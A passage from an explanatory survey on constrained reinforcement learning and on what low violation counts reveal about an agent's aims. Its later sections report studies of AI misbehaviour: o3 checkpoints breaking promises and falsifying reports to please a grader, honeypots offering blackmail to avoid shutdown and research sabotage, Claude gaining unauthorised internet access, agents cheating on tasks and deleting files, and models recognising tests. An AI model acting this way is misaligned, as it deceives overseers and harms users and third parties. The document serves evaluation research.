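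Speed limits were much easier. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on three of the four locomotion tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth. On HalfCheetah it had no cost and a return of 2,868. A version that penalised average cost was also tail-safe on the two tasks where it was tested, so OQ-SAC's success didn't depend on penalising the worst outcomes. Both versions used a fixed penalty weight chosen for each task, the approach Ray and colleagues wanted to replace.

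Simply lowering the average limit sometimes made a policy tail-safe too. With a training limit of 10 instead of 25, SAC-Lagrangian became tail-safe on HalfCheetah and had a return of 1,693. PPO-Lagrangian became tail-safe on Hopper with a limit of 5, but none of the limits tested made it tail-safe on HalfCheetah. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when an agent can often produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. This is close to a restatement of the result, and every success was in locomotion, so the experiments can't separate this explanation from other differences between the two kinds of task. They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run for each number:

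| Hazards | Return | Episodes within the limit | Average cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397 |

The agent with two hazards met the limit most often, but its worst episodes had much higher costs than those of the agent with one hazard. Only six of the two-hazard agent's 100 episodes had a cost above 25, so those six must have had an average cost of at least 177.

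### A switch based on the distribution of costs

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) had more success on PointGoal1. Its algorithm divides each episode's cost by the limit and caps the result at 1. With a limit of 25, a cost of 10 becomes 0.4, and costs of 26 and 500 both become 1. It then compares recent values with a reference distribution the designer considers acceptable, which specifies how many episodes should have no cost, how many may exceed the limit, and how the rest should be spread.

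The comparison gives an upper estimate of risk:

$$U = R_{\text{ref}} + \lambda D$$

$R_{\text{ref}}$ is the risk under the reference distribution, $D$ measures how far the recent costs depart from it, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the test is. If $U$ is low enough, the next update optimizes reward. Otherwise, it only reduces cost. CRPO switches in the same way but uses the average cost.

Chemingui and colleagues built SteinGate on CPO and trained it for 10 million steps with six seeds. They compared it with ordinary CPO and with EVO, which fits a statistical model to the largest costs. The table gives the share of episodes within the limit over the last fifth of training, and the average return in those episodes alone:

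| Task | CPO: share and return | EVO: share and return | SteinGate: share and return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.8%, 19.2 | 98.8%, 3.7 | 98.7%, 9.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 25.7%, 22.9 | 99.7%, 3.2 | 99.8%, 12.7 |
| PointCircle1 | 77.5%, 47.2 | 99.0%, 44.3 | 99.2%, 46.2 |
| CarCircle1 | 57.8%, 18.2 | 99.5%, 15.6 | 99.7%, 16.8 |

An agent can therefore stay within the limit in nearly every episode even on PointGoal1, where Tetteh and Fleming's much shorter runs failed. Doing so reduced the return only slightly on the Circle tasks but seems to have reduced it by about half on the Goal tasks. The exact reduction on the Goal tasks is uncertain, because CPO's return there comes from the quarter of episodes it completed safely, which may have had easier layouts.

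These results don't establish that SteinGate is safe in its worst episodes. Because it caps the costs, it can't distinguish a slight excess from a very large one. For example, if the 1.3% of PointGoal1 episodes over the limit cost 200 each, and the other episodes in the worst tenth cost 20 each, the worst tenth would average about 43.

### Unsafe answers offset by cautious ones

Peng and colleagues illustrate safety compensation with a language model that gives an answer with a cost of −10 to one prompt and an answer with a cost of 5 to another. The average cost is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, but the second answer is harmful, and extra caution on the first prompt does not protect the person who receives that answer.

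Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), counts only the harmful side of each answer's cost. It trains the model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda \max(0,\; C(x,y))\big]$$

along with the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the example, the two answers now count as 0 and 5, so their average is 2.5 and training continues to reduce the harm. P3O also uses a maximum with zero, but applies it after averaging, which would give no penalty here.

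In each training batch, RePO updates the model for helpfulness alone on safe answers and balances helpfulness against harm on unsafe ones. The weight on harm, $\lambda$, rises up to a fixed maximum as long as any answer is unsafe, and it never falls. It isn't a true Lagrange multiplier, because the rectified cost can't go below zero and so no policy can meet the constraint strictly, as Slater's condition requires.

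Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two small language models. The cost model used in training scored answers to one set of test prompts, and GPT-4o judged answers to a different and largely hostile set:

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
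| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Basic fine-tuning | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF met its average limit comfortably, yet nearly a quarter of its answers were unsafe according to the cost model. RePO reduced that share to under a tenth and made both models slightly more helpful than they were at the start, according to the reward model. Since RePO also lowered the average cost, some of the safety gain may come from stronger pressure against harm in general. The most direct evidence for safety compensation is a run that started with an average cost below zero, though nearly half the answers were unsafe. Safe RLHF did not improve safety further, while RePO kept reducing the number of unsafe answers.

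### Comparing whole distributions

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the new model's costs with those of a reference model from lowest to highest. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of answers doesn't exceed, so that $Q(0.9)$ marks the start of the worst 10%. Their method, RAD, requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\; Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q)\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

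The weights $w(q)$ determine which part of the distribution matters. Equal weights count improvements everywhere, while CVaR weights count only the worst answers.

This condition is weaker than it looks because it adds up improvements and ignores anything that gets worse. Suppose four answers from the reference model have costs of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and four from the new model have costs of −43, −1, 1 and 9. With equal weights, the average improvement is 10 because the rise from 3 to 9 is ignored. The new model therefore meets a requirement of $\kappa = 10$ even though its worst answer has become more harmful. It would fail if all the weight were on the worst quarter of answers. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds fully only if no part of the distribution gets worse, and report that any worsening usually shrinks towards zero by the end of training.

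The choice of weights mattered in their tests. They trained a small language model with seven weightings and compared each with Safe RLHF at a limit of −10. The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe. Five weightings did better, with CVaR highest at 97%, but equal weights gave 92% and a weighting on a single point of the distribution gave 88%. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, so comparing averages would have favoured the model with more unsafe answers. The CVaR version was also less helpful, although some other weightings improved safety with no clear loss of helpfulness.

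The advantage was smaller on HarmBench, a set of hostile prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 29% of prompts and more harmful on 25%, with ties on the rest.

### Violations before the final policy

Averaging over a training run lets cautious policies offset dangerous ones in the same way. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) distinguishes two ways of adding up violations over $K$ episodes, where $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$:

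$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - d\big)$$

The first sum allows *error cancellation*. In the courier's eight-update cycle, five policies are 15 above the limit and three are 25 below it, so after every cycle the first sum is 0 and the second has grown by 75. The cost rate allows the same cancellation.

Many guarantees for Lagrangian methods cover only the first sum, in which caution in one episode can offset a violation in another. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) argue that this offsetting isn't safe in practice. They give an algorithm for which the second sum, which doesn't allow offsetting, grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so 100 times as many episodes would produce about ten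 times the total violation. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) prove that a primal-dual algorithm can also keep the second sum growing more slowly than the number of episodes.

Common algorithms spend much of their training over the limit. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, PPO-Lagrangian had a violation rate of 68% while training on a task where a car pushes a box, and 81% on one where a racing car drives to goals. The paper's own controller reduced these rates to 42% and 47%. Of two finished policies trained with PID control on a swimming task, the one with the lower average cost broke the limit more often. It had an average cost of 21.3 and a violation rate of 38%, compared with 22.4 and 28% for the other.

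*CSPO* reports how often the average cost exceeds the limit and how many rounds the agent takes to recover. It starts counting violations only after 30% of training, which is reasonable for judging stability but leaves out the early phase, when an untrained agent is likely to do the most damage.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* sets a stricter standard by requiring every policy the agent uses during training to have an expected cost within the limit. Its theorem guarantees this with high probability.

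### What to report besides the average

Three invented policies, each with an average cost of 20 and episodes of 1,000 steps, show why no single extra number is enough:

| Costs | Episodes over 25 | Average cost of worst 10% | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 0% | 20 | 20 |
| 50 in 40% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 40% | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 in 2% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 2% | 200 | 1,000 |

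The last policy looks much safer than the middle one by the share of episodes over the limit, but less safe by the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. A report should include both measures, and preferably a plot of every episode's cost. It should also give the number of test episodes, because the last policy has a 13% chance of incurring no cost in a test of 100 episodes.

The report should also give results for each training run, because an average can hide a bad one. On the Walker2d task, OQ-SAC's worst-tenth cost averaged 10.7 over five runs, but it was 28.3 in one of them. Tetteh and Fleming recommend reporting how often episodes are safe and what return the agent earns in them, which would reveal an agent that is safe only when it does nothing.

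If mistakes during training can cause harm, the report also needs to include the number of training episodes that exceeded the cost limit and the total amount by which they exceeded it. Both figures should cover training from the first step, and episodes below the limit should not offset the excess from those above it.

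## What a low cost total shows about an agent's aims

Suppose a policy has no unsafe steps in any test episode, so its average cost and the cost of its worst tenth of episodes are both zero. Suppose too that the cost function counts every harm people care about. Even this perfect score doesn't show whether the agent is aligned, because its behaviour in untested situations depends on why it avoids the costs.

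In this section, an agent's *aims* are whatever its behaviour keeps following when circumstances change. Even a small network that steers a simulated robot can have an aim in this sense without having intentions.

### How much a clean test rules out

Chance limits the conclusion before aims come into it. If $p$ is the probability that an episode contains a violation, the probability of seeing none in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

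$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 1,000 test episodes are all free of violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.3% of episodes. A courier fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day could therefore have violations on about 300 of them and still have had a 5% chance of passing the test. *CRAX* scores each trained policy on 128 episodes. If all 128 were free of violations, the bound would be 2.3%.

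The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent. If a courier repeats ten street layouts 100 times each, the engineer has evidence from only ten different layouts. It also assumes that nobody used the test to choose the policy. If an engineer tests 20 policies that each have violations in 0.3% of episodes, each has a 5% chance of a clean test, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. An engineer who deploys that policy needs to test it again on new episodes before quoting the bound.

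Most importantly, the bound applies only to situations like those in the test. Suppose a courier robot always does damage at street markets, and one trip in 10,000 passes a market. A test of 1,000 trips has a 90% chance of missing the problem. If the company then moves the robot to a district where one trip in 20 passes a market, the violation rate rises to 5% even though the policy hasn't changed.

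Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude, the company's language model, gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet.

Anthropic found three of the four incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth turned up among transcripts with internet access that the search had missed. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would understate the risk when an agent has internet access, because the first stage of the later scan flagged only 2% of the transcripts for signs of such access.

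### Two couriers with the same record

Suppose the courier robot pulls a heavy trolley that cracks old paving. The cost function is 1 for each step on which the trolley does damage and 0 otherwise. In the training district, yellow tape surrounds every patch of old paving. One courier learns to recognise the paving and another the tape. Both go round every patch, so they have the same return and a cost total of 0.

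| Ground ahead | Courier that avoids old paving | Courier that avoids tape |
|---|---|---|
| Old paving with tape | Goes round | Goes round |
| Old paving without tape | Goes round | Drives over it |
| Sound paving with tape | Drives over it | Goes round |
| Sound paving without tape | Drives over it | Drives over it |

The training district contains only the first and last rows. The two couriers behave differently in the middle rows, but only the second row adds to the cost total. In the third row, the tape-avoiding courier just takes a longer route, which an engineer might mistake for caution.

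Extra tests in the same district don't help. Let $E$ be a clean test record. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{avoids tape} \mid E)}{\Pr(\text{avoids paving} \mid E)} = \frac{\Pr(E \mid \text{avoids tape})}{\Pr(E \mid \text{avoids paving})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{avoids tape})}{\Pr(\text{avoids paving})}$$

Both couriers would produce the clean record with the same probability, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change, whether the record covers a thousand episodes or a million.

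A single trip past old paving with no tape can be far more informative. Suppose the engineer initially thinks the two explanations are equally likely, and a tape-avoiding courier would crack the paving on 90% of such trips. If the trip causes no damage, the probability that the courier avoids tape drops from 50% to 9%.

The cost function is not at fault here, because it penalizes the damage itself and would penalize the second courier as soon as the tape came off. But we can't predict that from the cost total in the training district. In Safety Gym, nobody could run this test for hazard areas, because there is nothing fragile under the marked circles and an agent can only learn to avoid the marking.

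The second courier would crack untaped paving by accident, which Hubinger and Shah distinguished from trying to hurt people. A courier could have the same clean record and still aim to do damage whenever nobody was measuring it.

### Goal misgeneralisation

*Goal misgeneralisation* is a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something that only coincided with the intended goal during training.

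The best-known demonstration is a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a simple video game learned to run to the right through the level instead. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment alongside a 2018 medical example, in which a network trained to detect pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray rather than features of the disease. In both cases the outputs looked correct on the kind of data used for training.

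These cases show that the tape-avoiding courier is a realistic possibility, but they don't show how common such agents are. The problem was easy to diagnose once somebody suspected it, because an experimenter can move a coin or use X-rays from another hospital.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained language models on documents about a *model spec*, a statement of how a developer wants its model to behave. They did this before the usual fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical fine-tuning could still adopt different values, depending on which spec the earlier documents discussed. An engineer who inspected only the fine-tuning examples would miss this difference.

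### Whether a constraint survives a change of setting

The direct way to tell the couriers apart is to train them under a cost limit, stop training, change the task or the surroundings, and measure the costs again. Papers on constrained reinforcement learning more often test whether a cost function transfers. When Chirra and colleagues moved a cost function from one robot to another, for example, they trained the second robot from scratch, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent's learned caution carries over.

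In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) study the transfer of agents already trained under constraints. *CRAX* cites that work, but its own transfer experiment starts with an agent trained without constraints. Its researchers first trained PPO on the hardest level of a task with no cost limit. They then used the resulting network as the starting point for a constrained algorithm, which had the remaining half of the training steps to learn to be safe.

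Starting from the unconstrained network gave mixed results. On the Pathway task, agents trained directly under the limit were too cautious, and those that started from the unconstrained network made better use of the cost they were allowed. On Goal, it had no benefit. On Reach, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the limit after the transfer. An agent that has learned a task without regard to safety can evidently find it hard to learn safety later, but we can infer little from this about whether safety learned in one setting lasts in another.

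*CRAX* also trained agents on the easy, middle and hard levels of each task, in that order. This improved results on Pathway and Height, and for most methods on Reach. The cost limit applied throughout, so the agents could correct their mistakes at each new level. A courier that had learned to avoid tape would likewise crack some untaped paving, incur the cost and learn from it. Its final total would not show that its first lesson hadn't carried over.

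The cost in the first episodes after the change, before any further training, is more informative. A low cost in those episodes would show that the agent had learned something more general than the original markings, at least for changes of that kind.

### Serving users or pleasing the grader

Removing the tape works because an engineer knows what the tape is. With language models, the misleading signal may be the measurement itself. During reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores a model's outputs. Højmark and colleagues use the term *reward-seeker* for a model that does what it expects the grader to reward. Whenever the grader rewards what users want, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that does what its users want.

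An engineer can't expose a reward-seeker simply by adding more graded examples, since a model that correctly predicts the grader will do well on those too. Højmark and colleagues instead change what the model believes about the grader. They take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader prefers behaviour $f$ and the developer's leadership prefers the opposite, $\neg f$. The other set reverses the preferences. If $R$ is how often a copy shows behaviour $f$, the measure is

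$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{leadership wants } \neg f) - R(\text{grader wants } \neg f,\ \text{leadership wants } f)$$

A positive difference means that behaviour follows the grader. The grader's preference needs to oppose the users' because a model that learns only that the grader likes some style might reasonably infer that users like it too. In preliminary experiments without an opposing preference, the method failed to identify what models had been trained to follow.

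Højmark and colleagues applied the method to saved versions, or *checkpoints*, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Difference |
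|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Someone who tested only the second copy of the late checkpoint would see a fairly honest model. The first copy came from the same network and had read the same kind of documents, but it broke nine out of ten promises. The second copy's good score depended on what it believed about the grader. A second test, in which the model could complete its task by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

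The change also appeared in behaviour with no moral content, such as whether the model used single or double quotation marks in its code. Across 14 coding tests, the model's preference for the grader's style over anyone else's increased during training. The balance between users, leadership and European law, which served as a comparison, changed much less.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, one each to please the grader, users and leadership, and tested whether they could identify whom each model was trained to please. They mostly could, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. On one coding-style choice, one of these models shifted towards the grader by an average of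 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second pair of models, the average shift was 15 points compared with 2.

The evidence on o3 comes from one training run of an older model, on mostly short programming tasks, and the released version of o3 differed from these checkpoints. As a side effect, both sets of invented documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of promise-breaking well below its starting level, perhaps because so much of their text was about honesty. If the method detects no reward-seeking in a new model, that may be only because the documents didn't change the model's beliefs. A positive result is therefore easier to interpret than a negative one, as with cost totals.

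### Training on cases like the test

A low score is least informative when developers have trained a model on cases that resemble the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured this effect with *honeypots*, fictional situations in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it. In one, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. The share of episodes in which the model takes the unethical option works like an average cost total with at most one unit of cost per episode.

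They tried several ways of lowering this share for Claude Sonnet 4:

| Extra training | Share of honeypots with misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of refusing similar honeypots | 15% |
| Similar examples with better ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples, 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% |

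*Tokens* are the short pieces of text that language models process. In the last row, the user faced the dilemmas and the model only gave advice, so the training looked quite different from the test.

The last two rows have nearly the same score but mean different things. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, and that the model trained on advice did better on a broad audit than the models trained on honeypots. The same problem appeared in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial honeypots. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

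Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider this kind of training risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. More broadly, training a model against any detector can teach it to avoid detection without fixing the underlying problem.

In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This closely resembles the yellow tape example, since the name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong. Kutasov and colleagues think the model was falling back on what it had learned from stories about AI, and had associated some of its safety training with the character called Claude.

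The result for advice is also the best evidence here in favour of behavioural scores. The dilemmas in training looked different from the honeypots, so a low honeypot score after that training suggests the model learned something fairly general. But Kutasov and colleagues write that even the 0% score of Claude Opus 4.5 reflects performance on the current tests and doesn't guarantee safety in all situations.

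### Cheating rates as cost totals

The reward-hacking test in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated. This measure is much like a cost total, since each run in effect has a cost of 1 if the agent cheated and 0 if it didn't. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

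The rate shares several weaknesses with a 0-or-1 cost. An agent that gave up on every task would score 0%, like the simulated robots that stayed safe by standing still. A trivial shortcut also counts the same as a serious one. Faisal describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

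Repeating a scenario measures how consistently the agent behaves in that scenario, but gives little information about how it behaves in others. If an agent never cheated in 25 scenarios chosen at random from a larger collection, the 95% upper bound on the share of that collection in which it would cheat is 11%, however many times the tester repeated each one. Gray Swan's researchers write their own scenarios, so even this bound would only be a rough guide to real work.

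Gray Swan sensibly keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but developers can still train on similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues trained on newly generated honeypots rather than the test itself, and this lowered the score without improving results on the wider audits.

The cheating rate also depends on the instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Stricter instructions against cheating reduced the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest wording, and for four models an instruction increased the cheating. Someone who deployed these models with different instructions therefore couldn't rely on the 8.5% figure.

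Missed violations are another source of error. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to review each agent's reasoning and actions for cheating. The institute treats the rates it finds as lower bounds because the reviewer may miss some cases. Runs recorded as clean may therefore include violations, and the 0.3% bound for 1,000 episodes doesn't allow for them.

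A high total is still useful evidence about an agent's aims, and much stronger evidence than a low one. Many kinds of agent can have a clean record, including one that avoids tape and one that wants to please its grader, but an agent that reliably does what users intend is unlikely to cheat in most of its runs. Incompetence, unclear instructions or a faulty monitor could also explain a high total. An engineer can check those explanations by reading the runs, whereas a clean record has no incidents to investigate.

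High rates of cheating may also predict problems elsewhere. Cawley (2026) reports this view of the Gray Swan results in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments in which training models to cheat openly also made them misbehave on unrelated prompts.

Totals are also useful for comparing versions of the same system. Suppose one version of a courier has violations in 10 of 1,000 test trips and the next has them in 50 of the same 1,000. The increase is far too large to be chance, so the engineer knows the update made something worse, even without knowing either version's aims. Such *regression testing* needs only a stable test and a consistent cost function. High honeypot rates similarly helped Anthropic find problems with the Claude 4 models, and the company revised its safety training as a result.

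### What evaluators ask for besides scores

A developer arguing that a model won't cause a catastrophe has to account for aims its tests might not reveal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes this argument in eight claims, one of which is that serious hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Only one of Anthropic's four kinds of evidence for this claim is its assessment of the models' alignment. The others are its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and an analysis of how it trained the models in question.

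Other claims don't depend on the models having good aims. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong hidden capabilities and that its monitoring and security would probably limit many kinds of harm. The argument from limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable, even if their scores on behavioural tests stay as low. Anthropic also lists as a weakness of its case that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that recognises a test could behave well in it for the same reason that the late o3 checkpoint kept its promises.

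METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, has used a similar range of evidence. Its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 drew on outside research, METR's own measurements of the length of tasks the model could complete, and non-public material from Anthropic. Anthropic also shared a private version of the report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

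Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less access for the review that deals most directly with aims, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, call their review relatively lightweight, and expect different terms for future engagements. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process.
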